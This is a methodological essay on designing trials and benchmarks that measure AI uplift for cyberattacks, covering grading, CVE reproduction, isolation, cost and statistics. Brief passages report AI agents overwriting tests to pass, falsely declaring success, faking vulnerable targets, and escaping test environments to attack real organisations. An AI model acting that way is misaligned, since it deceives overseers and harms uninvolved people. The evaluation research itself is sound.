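Results on a single host can also set an upper limit on the uplift for a larger attack. If only 5% of novices with AI can break into the host, and the real way into a network is at least as hard, then at most 5% of similar people could complete an attack that starts with that step, so the uplift for the whole attack can't exceed 5 percentage points. A high success rate on the host doesn't show that uplift for the whole attack is high, because everyone who gets in might fail at the next stage.

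A trial needs a network, not just a single host, to measure whether AI helps people steal an organisation's data, take over its domain or stay hidden. A network is also a better test for skilled attackers if nearly all of them can break into a single host unaided, since AI may help them mainly with what comes afterwards. To measure concealment, the trial needs defenders who respond. Sperisen and colleagues reach a similar view after testing AI agents at RAND, and call for evaluations with active defenders instead of passive vulnerable systems.

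Organisers can test the later stages on a smaller network by giving participants a foothold at the start, as the OSCP exam does with its Active Directory section. Everyone then attempts lateral movement, including people who would not have broken in on their own. But multiplying their success rate by the rate from a separate trial of entry could give the wrong success rate for the whole attack, because people who can break in are probably also better at the later stages.

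## Can success be checked automatically and correctly?

Organisers can score an attack on a host in four main ways:

- asking for a flag from a protected file
- inspecting the target for signs of a successful attack
- giving credit for milestones along the route
- having a person read the log of what the participant typed.

A program can do the first two, and sometimes the third, without human help. Any of the four can record success for someone who failed (a false positive) or failure for someone who succeeded (a false negative).

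### Flags

On a boot-to-root machine, the operating system prevents anyone without root's rights from reading root's files, so a participant who submits the root flag has almost certainly got past that restriction. A long random flag is practically impossible to guess.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten widely used tests of AI agents against a checklist. Seven had faults in how they judged results, and seven had faults in how they set up tasks. Cybench, whose puzzles use flags, met all 12 checks that applied to it in these two areas.

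The main risk of a false positive is a leaked flag. If every participant's machine has the same flag, one person can pass it to another. Organisers can prevent this by giving each participant's machine a different flag. A shared flag then doesn't work, and organisers can tell who shared it. But a participant can still explain the solution to another, who can then collect their own flag. Organisers may also leave a copy of the flag unprotected, for example in a container's published build file.

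Flags produce false negatives too. A participant may become root in the last minute and run out of time to submit the flag. Flags also don't register attacks that do harm without reading a file, such as shutting down a website.

### Inspecting the target

CVE-Bench, the set of 40 real web-application flaws, inspects the target instead. Zhu and colleagues tell the AI agent to achieve any one of eight outcomes:

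- make the website stop responding
- read files on the server
- create a file in a protected place
- change data in the database
- read a secret table in the database
- log in as the administrator without authorisation
- give an ordinary account higher privileges
- make the server send a request to a forbidden address.

For a WordPress site, the grading program checks for all eight outcomes. For example, it loads the home page to test whether the site still responds, compares a fingerprint of one database table with the original, and looks up when the administrator last logged in. For the two outcomes that involve reading data, the agent has to upload what it read, much like submitting a flag.

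The other outcomes are changes or events that could have another cause. For example, if a participant's scanning tool overloads the website, the grader would record a successful attack even though the participant hadn't exploited the vulnerability.

The list is also incomplete, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the grader misses attacks with any other outcome. They left out deleting files because deleting important ones often stops the website from responding, which the grader already detects. But an attacker who deleted files the site didn't need would get no credit.

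Where the grader runs also matters. CVE-Bench's grader shares a container with the web application so that it can monitor the application continuously. The instructions forbid attacking the grader, but some agents still wasted effort analysing it. The risk of tampering is greater on a boot-to-root machine, because a successful participant has root access and can alter any program on it, including a grader. The checklist paper found a similar problem in SWE-Lancer, a test of software engineering, where an agent could overwrite the test files with ones that always pass and score 100% without completing any tasks.

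*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 72 tasks drawn from CVEs and public security reports about AI-agent software. The attacker works from one container against a target in another, and a separate program that the attacker can't reach decides whether the attack succeeded. The attacker's own report would be an unreliable measure of success. OpenAI's Codex agent, which was used for comparison, succeeded in 83 of 216 runs, but in another 92 it declared itself finished without having succeeded.

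A grader can also crash. *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* (Bulanek, 2026) reports that CVE-Bench's grader returned an error on several targets where an agent had reported critical findings, and that the benchmark recorded these runs as failures. This is a single vendor's account, as Bulanek founded the security company Penetrify, and the agent's findings could have been wrong. But if a grader crashes, the organisers should treat the result as missing, because recording it as a failure makes the success rate too low.

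### Why CVE-Bench overstated success

The best-documented errors in CVE-Bench are false positives. The checklist paper, whose authors include some of the benchmark's developers, describes two.

One case involved an attack that makes a database pause and works out its contents from the length of the delay. The grader searched the database's log for an instruction to pause. But the instruction can appear in the log without the database carrying it out, so an agent could pass just by including it in a request. Zhu and colleagues report that this flaw overstated success by 32.5 percentage points.

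One attack goal in CVE-Bench was to make the web server contact a forbidden address. The grader recorded a success whenever anything contacted that address, so agents could pass by contacting it directly over the test network, without attacking the web server. According to *CVE-Bench v2.0*, a post about the revised benchmark, the developers became suspicious because an agent using GPT-4o, a relatively weak model, kept succeeding on a fairly complex task.

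In version 2.0, the address accepts traffic only from the web application. Success rates fell by up to 10% after this change. According to the post, the change affects three of the 40 tasks. That is only 7.5%, so the 10% may be a relative fall or come from a different set of runs. Version 2.0 also grades the pausing attack more strictly.

The 32.5 points can't be a correction to the results in the original CVE-Bench paper, because the highest success rate there was 25%. They presumably come from other runs, since Zhu and colleagues say they improved a benchmark during its development.

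OpenAI used version 1.0 of CVE-Bench when GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% in 2026. That score may include false positives of both kinds, unless OpenAI had corrected the grader.

### Milestones and Meta's reviewer

Flags and CVE-Bench's outcomes give little or no credit for partial progress, while milestones, such as the four phases in Meta's trial, do give credit for it. In that trial, the study lead corrected participants' own reports using stricter criteria than the participants had used.

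| Phase | What participants had to be able to say or do | What the reviewer had to find in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Network reconnaissance | Say which services were running | A network scan that showed the relevant services |
| Vulnerability identification | Have an idea of what to attack next | Discovery of the correct password or flaw |
| Exploitation | Run commands on the target | A first command as an ordinary user |
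| Privilege escalation | Run commands as root | A first command as root |

The two standards differ most for vulnerability identification, because a participant could honestly report having an idea of what to attack even if the idea is wrong.

The reviewer's standard for reconnaissance could also produce false negatives. Some participants tried to use a service on Antique without first scanning for it, and Wan and colleagues gave no credit for finding a service that way. A participant could therefore lose credit for reconnaissance if Llama sensibly advised trying a likely service straight away.

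A user flag and a root flag could not have scored the first two attack phases in Meta's trial. A participant can read the user flag only after gaining a foothold, which is the end of the third phase. Before that, the evidence of progress is on the participant's own computer or in their head. Novices completed 32 phases without Llama and 39 with it. None reached root, and at most 10 of the 32 phases and 13 of the 39 can have been footholds, so the two flags would have missed at least 22 phases without Llama and 26 with it.

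Organisers can sometimes add an earlier flag. On Wifinetic, participants had to open a backup file to find the password, so a third flag could have gone in that file. This works less well when the step is recognising that a version number is out of date, because participants can see the number without realising what it means. Participants who find an extra flag also learn that they are on the right track. Organisers could instead ask participants to name the flaw, without telling them whether the answer is right.

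Milestones also assume a particular route, so someone who reaches root another way may miss several of them. Organisers can give full credit to anyone who reaches root, but that doesn't help a participant who is halfway along a different route when time runs out.

Human review can recognise such progress, but reading a log for every session is a lot of work. Terminal logs also don't show what people do in a web browser, so a reviewer relying on them would miss much of an attack on a website. And with only one reviewer, there is no way to measure how often two people would agree on a grade.

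AI models could do some of this reading, but they make mistakes too. In Meta's separate test of phishing messages, an AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.89 with those of four human raters. But in its test of AI agents attacking a Windows server, an AI judge produced false positives. Wan and colleagues suggest combining the verdicts of several models.

### Routes that nobody planned

A correct flag doesn't show that the participant used the intended flaw. One CVE-Bench task contains a payroll application with a catalogued database flaw, CVE-2024-37831. An agent received a description of this flaw, but found a different one in the login form that was easier to exploit and used it to log in as the administrator. The grader counted this as a success.

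Zhu and colleagues found that the same agent system also exploited easier flaws when it had no description. They use this to explain why, surprisingly, the system succeeded more often over five attempts without a description than with one.

Unplanned routes are more likely in real software than in a small puzzle. A puzzle may have only a hundred lines of code, and its author can check every one. A real product may have hundreds of thousands of lines, and an organiser who wants a known flaw has to install an old version, which also lacks fixes for flaws found later. Suppose an old version has ten other usable flaws, and each participant has an independent 2% chance of finding each one. The share of participants who find at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, compared with 2% for a puzzle with one extra flaw.

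The number of routes can also grow after the organisers build a machine. A newly published exploit for a Linux kernel flaw may give root access on every older machine with the same kernel.

While testing their AI agent system on known flaws in 12 projects, Liang and colleagues found eight other vulnerabilities in four of those projects. They left these out of the success rates, so an agent that found one got no credit for it.

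The infrastructure around the target can also provide an unintended route. In two of OpenAI's cyber-range scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited a logging service that exposed secrets. One was the scenario with security alerts, which the model could no longer complete after OpenAI fixed the logging. In the other, OpenAI intended the model to find a flaw in the encryption of network traffic, but it recovered the password it needed from log data. After the fix, the model found the intended flaw.

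The original pass was therefore misleading about the model's ability in only one of the two scenarios. The flag was the same in both, and OpenAI discovered the difference by studying what the model had done.

OpenAI also removed an unintended vulnerability from a third scenario. The older GPT-5.2-Codex passed that scenario, while GPT-5.3-Codex, which did better overall, failed it. That would make sense if the older model had used the vulnerability, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did.

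Whether an unplanned route counts as an error depends on what the organisers want to measure. Logging in through the payroll system's other flaw is a success if they are measuring whether people can take over an application, but a false positive if they are measuring whether people can exploit a particular CVE. Using secrets found in a test's own logs is harder to classify, because real companies leave secrets in logs too, and OpenAI calls the model's methods realistic but unintended. Organisers should decide which routes count before they know which group would benefit.

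### How scoring errors change the measured uplift

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a check. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it records as successes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it records as failures. If p is the real success rate, then

recorded success rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

The first part counts real successes that the check detects, and the second counts failures that it mistakes for successes. Rearranging gives

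recorded success rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p.

If the check is equally accurate for people with and without AI, the term (1 − specificity) is the same for both groups and disappears when one rate is subtracted from the other:

recorded uplift = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × real uplift.

With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, the multiplier is 0.85, so a real uplift of 20 percentage points is measured as 17. Errors that are equally common in both groups shrink the measured uplift, as long as the check is better than chance, and make it harder to detect. If the real success rates are 40% and 60%, a trial with this check needs about 40% more participants than a trial with a perfect check to detect the difference as reliably.

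False positives matter most when few people succeed. If nobody succeeds without AI and 5% succeed with it, the same check would record success rates of 10% and 14.25%. Two-thirds of the AI group's recorded successes would be false, so an organiser who looked only at that group's success rate would greatly overestimate the danger.

Errors in checking success that differ between the groups can make the measured uplift too high or too low. In the table, the real success rates are always 40% without AI and 60% with it.

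| Scoring errors | Recorded success without AI | Recorded success with AI | Recorded uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.90 in both groups | 44% | 61% | 17 points |
| As above, but specificity falls to 0.80 with AI | 44% | 65% | 21 points |
| As above, but sensitivity falls to 0.80 with AI, and specificity stays at 0.90 | 44% | 52% | 8 points |

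The third row could arise in a trial about one particular CVE if the check accepts any route and AI helps people find unplanned ones. The recorded uplift is then close to the real one only because two errors nearly cancel out. If AI had no real effect and 40% of both groups succeeded, the same errors would produce an apparent uplift of 6 points.

The fourth row could arise if the organisers want to count every takeover but the check detects only the planned route. People with AI would then get no credit for the extra routes they found, and the measured uplift would be less than half of the real uplift.

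Neither Meta's nor RAND's published results show which group finds more unplanned routes. AI agents find some, but a chatbot could steer people towards the best-known exploit, which is usually the planned one. If AI helps people try many more attacks, a check that can count a failed attempt as a success, such as CVE-Bench's original log search, would produce more false positives in the AI group.

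### Finding the errors

Organisers can find some errors before a trial begins. Zhu and colleagues recommend using an automatic solver that completes each task, to show that the task is possible and the check accepts a correct solution. Testing attempts that should fail is just as useful. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because the requests in those tasks were impossible and the grader only checked that the database hadn't changed. For a vulnerable host, organisers could run the check on an untouched machine, after a heavy scan, and after an attack that nearly works.

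Zhu and colleagues also recommend checking the results of a pilot run for odd patterns. If agents fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

After the trial, a reviewer can read the logs of every participant the check marked as successful and a random sample of those it marked as failed. The sample of failures is needed to find false negatives, since reading the successes would reveal only false positives. The reviewer shouldn't know who had AI, although text pasted from a chatbot may give it away.

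Suppose each group has 100 people and the scoring errors are those in the second row of the table. Without AI, the check records 44 successes. A full review would remove 6 false ones and add 2 that the check missed, leaving 40. With AI, the check records 61 successes, and the review would remove 4 and add 3, leaving 60. The uplift is again 20 points. This method also works if the check's error rates differ between the two groups, whereas dividing the recorded uplift by 0.85 works only if the rates are equal.

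## How cheaply and exactly can a machine be reused?

Once a machine exists, copying it takes almost no effort. Building the first one is harder because the public records of many real flaws leave out details the builder needs.

An exact repeat requires every copy to have the same software versions, since even a minor update may fix the flaw. Each copy must also start with the same files, passwords and running services, and only the flag should differ. Each participant needs a private copy, because people sharing a host can read each other's files or crash a service someone else is using. The copies should also have equal memory and processing power, or someone with a slow machine will lose time for reasons unrelated to AI.

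### Containers and virtual machines

A container uses the kernel of the computer it runs on, which makes it small and quick to start. An organiser can run dozens on one computer and delete each after use. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. It takes up more space and starts more slowly, but it can run Windows or an old version of Linux whatever the computer underneath runs. The organiser can also save a snapshot, a record of the entire machine at one moment, and return to it later.

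The last stage of the CSIRT-MU machine described earlier is privilege escalation through a real flaw in the Linux kernel. A container shares the kernel of the computer it runs on, so it would have the flaw only if that computer did, and a participant who exploited it might take over the computer running everyone else's copies. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the participant would control only their own copy.

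Containers therefore suit flaws in web applications and software libraries, while kernel flaws and most Windows flaws need virtual machines. An organiser can also give each participant a virtual machine with containers inside it.

### How often can a CVE be rebuilt?

Before anyone can copy a CVE-derived machine, somebody has to get the old software running and show that the flaw works. In *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities* (Mu, Cuevas and colleagues, 2018), five analysts tried to reproduce 368 memory-handling flaws in Linux software, 291 of them from the CVE catalogue, to measure how hard this is for experts.

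When the analysts used a single report from a popular security forum, they reproduced the flaw between 4.5% and 43.8% of the time, depending on the forum. Using every report they could find, plus sensible guesses about missing details, they reproduced 54.9% of the flaws. Extensive debugging by hand raised this to 95.9%. Most reports didn't explain how to install the software, but the analysts could often guess that. They had more trouble with the 26.4% of flaws that no report explained how to trigger.

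The project took 3,600 hours, or just under 10 hours per flaw. That is within the 5 to 24 hours that each CVE-Bench task required.

AI can now do some of this work. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) introduces CVE-GENIE, a system of AI agents that starts from a CVE entry. The agents collect the source code and public reports, install the vulnerable version, write an exploit, and write a program that releases a flag if the exploit works. Other agents review each stage. If every stage passes, the system saves a snapshot of the virtual machine, the exploit and the checking program.

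CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 recent CVEs in open-source software, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. It isn't clear how fully that average counts failed attempts, but the cost per success is low either way. The researchers capped spending at $5 per CVE and ran the system up to three times, so even if every CVE had used the full $5 each time, the total would be $12,615, or about $29 per success.

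Other researchers have had very different success rates, mostly because they chose different flaws and gave the builder different information.

| Study | Flaws | Who rebuilt them | Starting information | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | 368 memory flaws in Linux software | Five human experts | All public reports they could find | 54.9%, or 95.9% after debugging |
| Ullah and colleagues | 841 flaws in open-source software | Specialised AI system, up to three attempts | CVE entry, with patches and reports where available | 51% |
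| Lotfi and colleagues | 102 flaws in open-source software | Specialised AI system, with occasional human help | CVE entry and related public information | 70% |
| Liu and colleagues | 80 flaws in web software | General and security AI agents, three attempts | Source code and CVE description | 22.5% for the best combination of agent and model |
| He and colleagues | 30 flaws in routers, cameras and similar devices | Five AI models, three attempts each | CVE identifier only | 5.3% of 150 pairings of a model with a flaw |

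The third row comes from *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, 2025), which left out commercial products such as Cisco's and Microsoft's because access to them is restricted, along with some flaws that needed physical hardware. Its 70% is therefore weak evidence about the products that large organisations buy.

In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that installation was a major obstacle for agents. Given only an application's source code, the agents produced a working installation in 20% to 38.8% of cases, depending on the agent and model. They struggled most with applications that need several parts working together, such as a website, a database and a login system. The researchers had built all 80 environments by hand, so installation was possible in every case. They excluded projects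 larger than 30 megabytes, which probably removed some of the hardest installations.

The last row is from *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents only a CVE identifier. The agents had to find the device's firmware (its built-in software) and get it running without the device. In 450 runs, the models succeeded on only 5 of the 30 flaws between them. This is a reason for benchmark designers to avoid network edge devices.

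Newer models have overtaken all the ones tested in these studies, so the AI success rates may now be much higher. Human experts were already able to reproduce nearly all the flaws in Mu and colleagues' sample, given enough time.

But reproducing a flaw is only part of building a task for a trial. The organiser would still have to add a flag and usually a route to root. Many of these flaws also only crash a program, which gives an attacker no foothold. The most useful ones let the attacker run commands or code on the target. CVE-GENIE reproduced 4 of 11 flaws in one such category and 9 of 19 in another, or 43% of the two combined.

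### When the builder makes a fake

An automatic builder can also produce an imitation that looks like the real software. In 204 of the 450 ReproBench runs (45.3%), the agent wrote an imitation of the vulnerable device and attacked that. For one Xiaomi flaw, the agent assumed in 14 of 15 runs that the firmware was unavailable and wrote an imitation without trying to download it. In the other run, it checked and found the firmware on the company's public download site.

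Ullah and colleagues had similar trouble while developing CVE-GENIE. The agent sometimes built a simplified substitute when an installation failed, and at other times installed the latest version of a package, which no longer had the flaw. CVE-GENIE uses reviewing agents to catch such mistakes. When the researchers removed them in a test on 15 CVEs that the full system could reproduce, only 8 reproductions were valid.

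A substitute of this kind is a planted flaw labelled as a CVE. It brings back the distortion that real software was supposed to remove, and the organiser might not notice because the flag would still work. A person should therefore confirm that each machine runs the genuine product in the right version, which is a small job at three machines per trial.

### Save the machine as well as the recipe

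A recipe like Vulhub's is small and easy to inspect, but it depends on other people's websites. If a maintainer deletes an old package, the recipe stops working. It is worse if the recipe doesn't specify every component's version, because the same instructions may install a patched version a year later. Then nobody could complete the task as intended, and the trial would record zero uplift whether or not AI helps.

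For two of the 30 flaws in ReproBench, the download addresses were dead or worked only in certain regions, and almost no run obtained the firmware.

Organisers can avoid most of this by saving the finished machine. Mu and colleagues prepared Docker files for their flaws, and their page *Vulnerability Reproduction DataSet* also offers complete virtual machines. A saved machine needs no downloads, but it can still develop small faults, such as an expired security certificate. Running an automatic solver before each trial would reveal most of them. The build recipe is still worth keeping because it shows other researchers what is on the machine and makes variants easier to build.

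### Machines on someone else's platform

An organiser who runs a trial on a commercial platform doesn't have to build the machines, but usually can't save copies of them. The platform can change or withdraw a machine, so a later researcher may be unable to repeat the trial.

At Hack The Box's rate of one retirement a week, a typical machine stays active for about 20 weeks, roughly as long as RAND's trial lasted. If a similar trial used active machines, the platform would probably publish some solutions before the last participants had their turn. Retired machines avoid this change during the trial, but their solutions are already public and most of the machines require a subscription.

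Everyone working at the same time also needs their own account, so the number of accounts an organiser can obtain may limit the size of the trial. If the platform's terms don't allow research use or AI agents, the organiser needs permission. Free downloads from VulnHub avoid the subscription and let the organiser keep a copy, but their solutions are public too.

### What the last attacker leaves behind

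An attack changes the target. The attacker may leave behind a program, a new account or a file of passwords that the next attacker can use. When Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to AI agents, one model used the progress another model had made earlier, which saved time and money.

In an uplift trial, this could produce a false result. Someone without AI might gain a foothold on a host and leave a working account there. If a participant with AI then receives the same host and finds the account, the measured uplift will include the earlier person's work.

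Organisers should therefore restore the target to its saved starting state before every attempt, or delete it and start a new copy. They should do the same with the attacking computer, whose command history and notes could reveal even more than the target. In ReproBench, the researchers gave each of the 450 runs its own container and discarded it afterwards.

Participants also need resets during a session, because an exploit may crash the service it attacks. A reset removes any foothold they had gained. The fairest approach is to stop the clock while the machine restarts, record every reset, and apply the same rule to participants with and without AI. If those with AI try more attacks and so crash more services, counting restart time would make AI look less useful.

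### Keeping the attack inside the test

Organisers must also make sure that nobody attacks a real system by mistake. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, across three organisations in total (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

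Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out, although the company had told them they had no access, because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular. In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real company. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed anything.

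Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but a single such run can seriously harm people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. An organiser who had to stop a human trial halfway through might lose the remaining sessions and the money already spent on recruitment.

Organisers should block outside connections in the network itself instead of relying on instructions. Anthropic suggested that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents, but its later assessment casts doubt on this. When Anthropic edited the record of the harmful-software run to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions.

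This is harder in an uplift trial than in a test of AI alone, because participants in both groups need a search engine and half of them also need a chatbot. The organiser can provide these on a computer with internet access and have participants attack from a second computer that can reach only the target. Participants also need a controlled way to copy files between the two computers. An AI agent needs to connect to the company that runs its model, so the organiser has to allow that connection and block all others.

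Anthropic says that checking every possible route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The check takes roughly the same staff time per trial however many sessions there are, while monitoring takes more as the number of sessions rises.

### What a trial with 150 people would cost

Suppose that 150 people, half of them with AI, each spend four hours on each of three machines. That makes 450 sessions and 1,800 hours of participants' time. This estimate assumes that a cloud virtual machine costs $0.10 an hour, staff earn $75 an hour and participants earn $30 an hour.

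Each machine takes 80 staff hours to build. Setting up the flaws takes 10 to 48 of those hours if the foothold and the route to root each use a real flaw, and each takes as long to set up as a CVE-Bench task. Staff spend the rest writing and testing the automatic check and running a pilot. Each session uses two virtual machines, one to attack from and one as the target. One supervisor watches five participants at a time, and a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each session's log.

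| Part of the trial | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building three machines | 240 hours × $75 | $18,000 |
| Hosting: virtual machines | 3,600 machine-hours × $0.10 | $360 |
| Hosting: isolating and checking the network | 40 hours × $75 | $3,000 |
| Supervision: watching sessions | 360 hours × $75 | $27,000 |
| Supervision: reviewing logs | 150 hours × $75 | $11,250 |
| AI access | 75 people × $20 | $1,500 |
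| Participants' pay | 1,800 hours × $30 | $54,000 |
| Total | | $115,110 |

Renting the virtual machines accounts for 0.3% of the total budget, and would account for only 3% if cloud prices were ten times higher. Choosing between containers and virtual machines therefore has almost no effect on the budget, so an organiser should use whichever suits the flaws.

Supervision affects the total much more. With one supervisor per participant, watching the sessions would cost $135,000 instead of $27,000, nearly doubling the total. Automatic checking saves money mainly by reducing the time staff spend on logs. Automatic building saves less than you might expect from the $2.77 figure. Even if a system like CVE-GENIE halved the building time, the organiser would save $9,000, or 8% of the total.

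Repeating the trial on the same machines with 150 new people would save the $18,000 spent on building them, but it would still cost $97,110, only 16% less than the first trial. The saving is much greater when the participants are AI agents, since nobody has to recruit or pay them. After its human trial, RAND could give the same challenges to newer models without building any more.

Reuse becomes more expensive and less exact if the solutions leak. After the first trial, 150 people know something about each machine, and any of them might publish it. Changing the passwords, file names and route to root costs much less than building a new machine, but the second trial is then no longer an exact repeat of the first. The organiser can instead build two or three variants at the start, keep one in reserve, and assign the rest at random within each group. The first trial then shows whether the variants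 in use are equally difficult, and a short pilot can compare the reserve with them before the organiser uses it.

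## How should a trial use these machines to detect uplift?

A trial detects uplift when the gap between people with and without AI is too large to plausibly be due to chance. A trial that has a few dozen participants and scores only the root flag will often miss even a large uplift. Organisers can improve their chances of detecting it by choosing machines of suitable difficulty and recording how far each person gets.

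### How many people does a trial need?

Suppose that 30% of people take over a machine without AI and 48% do so with it. That is an uplift of 18 percentage points, the same as RAND's estimate for novices on its easiest chain. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there, and want at least an 80% chance of finding one that is. This second figure is the trial's power. The number of people needed in each group is

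n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with AI, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% power. For rates of 30% and 48%, n = (1.352 + 0.571)² ÷ 0.0324 = 114.1, so each group needs about 115 people.

Most trials are smaller. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies, and the median study had 110 participants. With 55 people in each group, a trial would detect this 18-point uplift only about half the time. Even if all 157 of RAND's participants had been novices, its trial would have had about a 64% chance of detecting the uplift at these success rates. Wan and colleagues explain that Meta's trial had only 62 people because supervisors, volunteers and Hack The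 Box accounts were in short supply.

Small changes in the plan can raise the number considerably.

| What the trial has to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| A rise from 30% to 48% | 115 |
| The same rise, if 16% of each group drop out and count as failures | 151 |
| The same rise, with a 0.5% risk of a false finding instead of 5% | 194 |
| A rise from 30% to 39% | 437 |
| A difference between novices' uplift (18 points) and technical participants' uplift (5 points) | 445 in each of four groups |

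The 16% dropout rate comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial in which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people for eight weeks of laboratory work. Of these, 25 left early or missed too many sessions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the 0.5% threshold for new claims about cause and effect.

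The last row assumes that technical participants go from 50% to 55%. A trial would then need 1,780 people to reliably show that novices gain more than technical participants, far more people than Meta or RAND recruited. Organisers with a limited budget would do better to recruit only the group that concerns them most.

### Machines that are too hard or too easy

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that almost nobody completes it, whether or not they have AI. Hong and colleagues asked novices to carry out a sequence of laboratory procedures for making a virus. Four of 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 without it. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters.

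Floor effects also mean that trials need more people. A trial needs 82 people per group to detect a doubling from 20% to 40%, but 1,141 per group to detect one from 2% to 4%.

The opposite problem is a ceiling effect, where nearly everyone succeeds unaided and AI has little room to raise the success rate. Participants who direct AI agents are especially likely to reach the ceiling, since Sperisen and colleagues found that agents could solve every challenge from RAND's trial in under an hour.

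Organisers can reduce both problems by running a pilot without AI and choosing machines that perhaps 20% to 50% of participants solve. The pilot should use the same kind of people as the trial, because a difficulty grade that reflects regular players' experience may not predict how hard beginners will find a machine. It also needs more than a handful of people, because if three out of ten succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. As a precaution, organisers can also include machines of different difficulty.

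### Scoring every phase

Recording only whether someone reached root throws away most of what happened.

The table uses the four phases from Meta's trial to estimate the size of this loss. In it, AI doubles the odds of getting through each phase, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. All the rates are invented.

| Phase | Complete it without AI | Complete it with AI | People needed per group if this is the only outcome |
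|---|---|---|---|
| Network reconnaissance | 80% | 89% | 260 |
| Vulnerability identification | 50% | 67% | 137 |
| Exploitation (foothold) | 20% | 33% | 172 |
| Privilege escalation (root) | 5% | 10% | 516 |

If the organisers record the furthest phase each person completed, a standard formula for ordered outcomes gives a sample size of 105 people per group, about a fifth of what they would need if they scored only whether each person gained root.

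Hong and colleagues used this approach on their biology data. They had planned an intermediate milestone for each task, but most milestones came late in the procedure, so they also divided four tasks into smaller steps. At 21 of the 22 steps, more people completed the step with AI than without it. They then estimated how much AI changed the odds of reaching a later step. Depending on the task, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

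Several of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed also favoured measuring progress by scoring parts of a task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for several measures of success at key points in a procedure, instead of one test of whether uplift occurred.

However, a single figure for progress assumes that AI changes the odds by about the same factor at every phase. If AI mainly helps people get started, as RAND's results suggest, the average will overstate how much AI helps with privilege escalation. Organisers should therefore also publish the share of people who completed each phase. They should define the phases and choose the main outcome before the trial, or they could pick whichever phase happens to show the largest gap.

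### Timing people who don't finish

Time taken is another useful outcome, especially on easy machines where nearly everyone succeeds. But it is hard to average, because some participants don't finish within the limit. If a participant has no foothold at the end of a one-hour session, the organisers know only that getting one would have taken more than 60 minutes.

Survival analysis is designed for such data. It treats an unfinished attempt as censored, meaning that the person contributes information only until observation stopped. Suppose ten people start and two gain a foothold after 20 minutes. At 30 minutes, a power cut ends the session for two others. At 45 minutes, two of the remaining six gain a foothold. The estimated chance of still having no foothold is then 8/10 × 4/6, or 53%, so the estimated success rate is 47%. Counting the two interrupted attempts as failures would give 40%,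 and excluding them would give 50%.

Treating people who leave early as censored works only if they would have done about as well as those who stay. That holds for people interrupted by a power cut, but usually not for those who give up, because people tend to give up when they are stuck. If AI helps novices partly by keeping them going, treating those who quit as censored would hide some of that benefit. Organisers should instead count those who quit as unfinished until the time limit.

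Comparing speed only among people who finish, as Meta and RAND did, can also hide a benefit. Suppose two groups of 100 people each have an hour. Without AI, 40 people finish, each in 30 minutes. With AI, 40 similar people finish in 20 minutes, and another 20, who wouldn't have finished without it, take 50. The average finisher takes 30 minutes in both groups, so AI appears to save no time. If everyone who doesn't finish is counted as taking the full 60 minutes, the averages are 48 minutes without AI and 42 with it.

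Hong and colleagues used this second average, the restricted mean. People with AI succeeded about six days earlier at one task, growing cells.

### Why results from later phases can mislead

Only people who gain a foothold can attempt privilege escalation. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start of a trial, but the people who reach privilege escalation may differ between the groups, because AI may have helped some of them gain the foothold.

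Suppose each group has 50 strong participants and 50 weak ones, and AI helps the weak ones gain a foothold but makes no difference to privilege escalation.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong participants who gain a foothold | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Weak participants who gain a foothold | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Strong participants who go on to reach root | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Weak participants who go on to reach root | 1 of 10 | 4 of 40 |
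| Success rate among everyone with a foothold | 42% | 30% |
| Success rate among everyone in the group | 21% | 24% |

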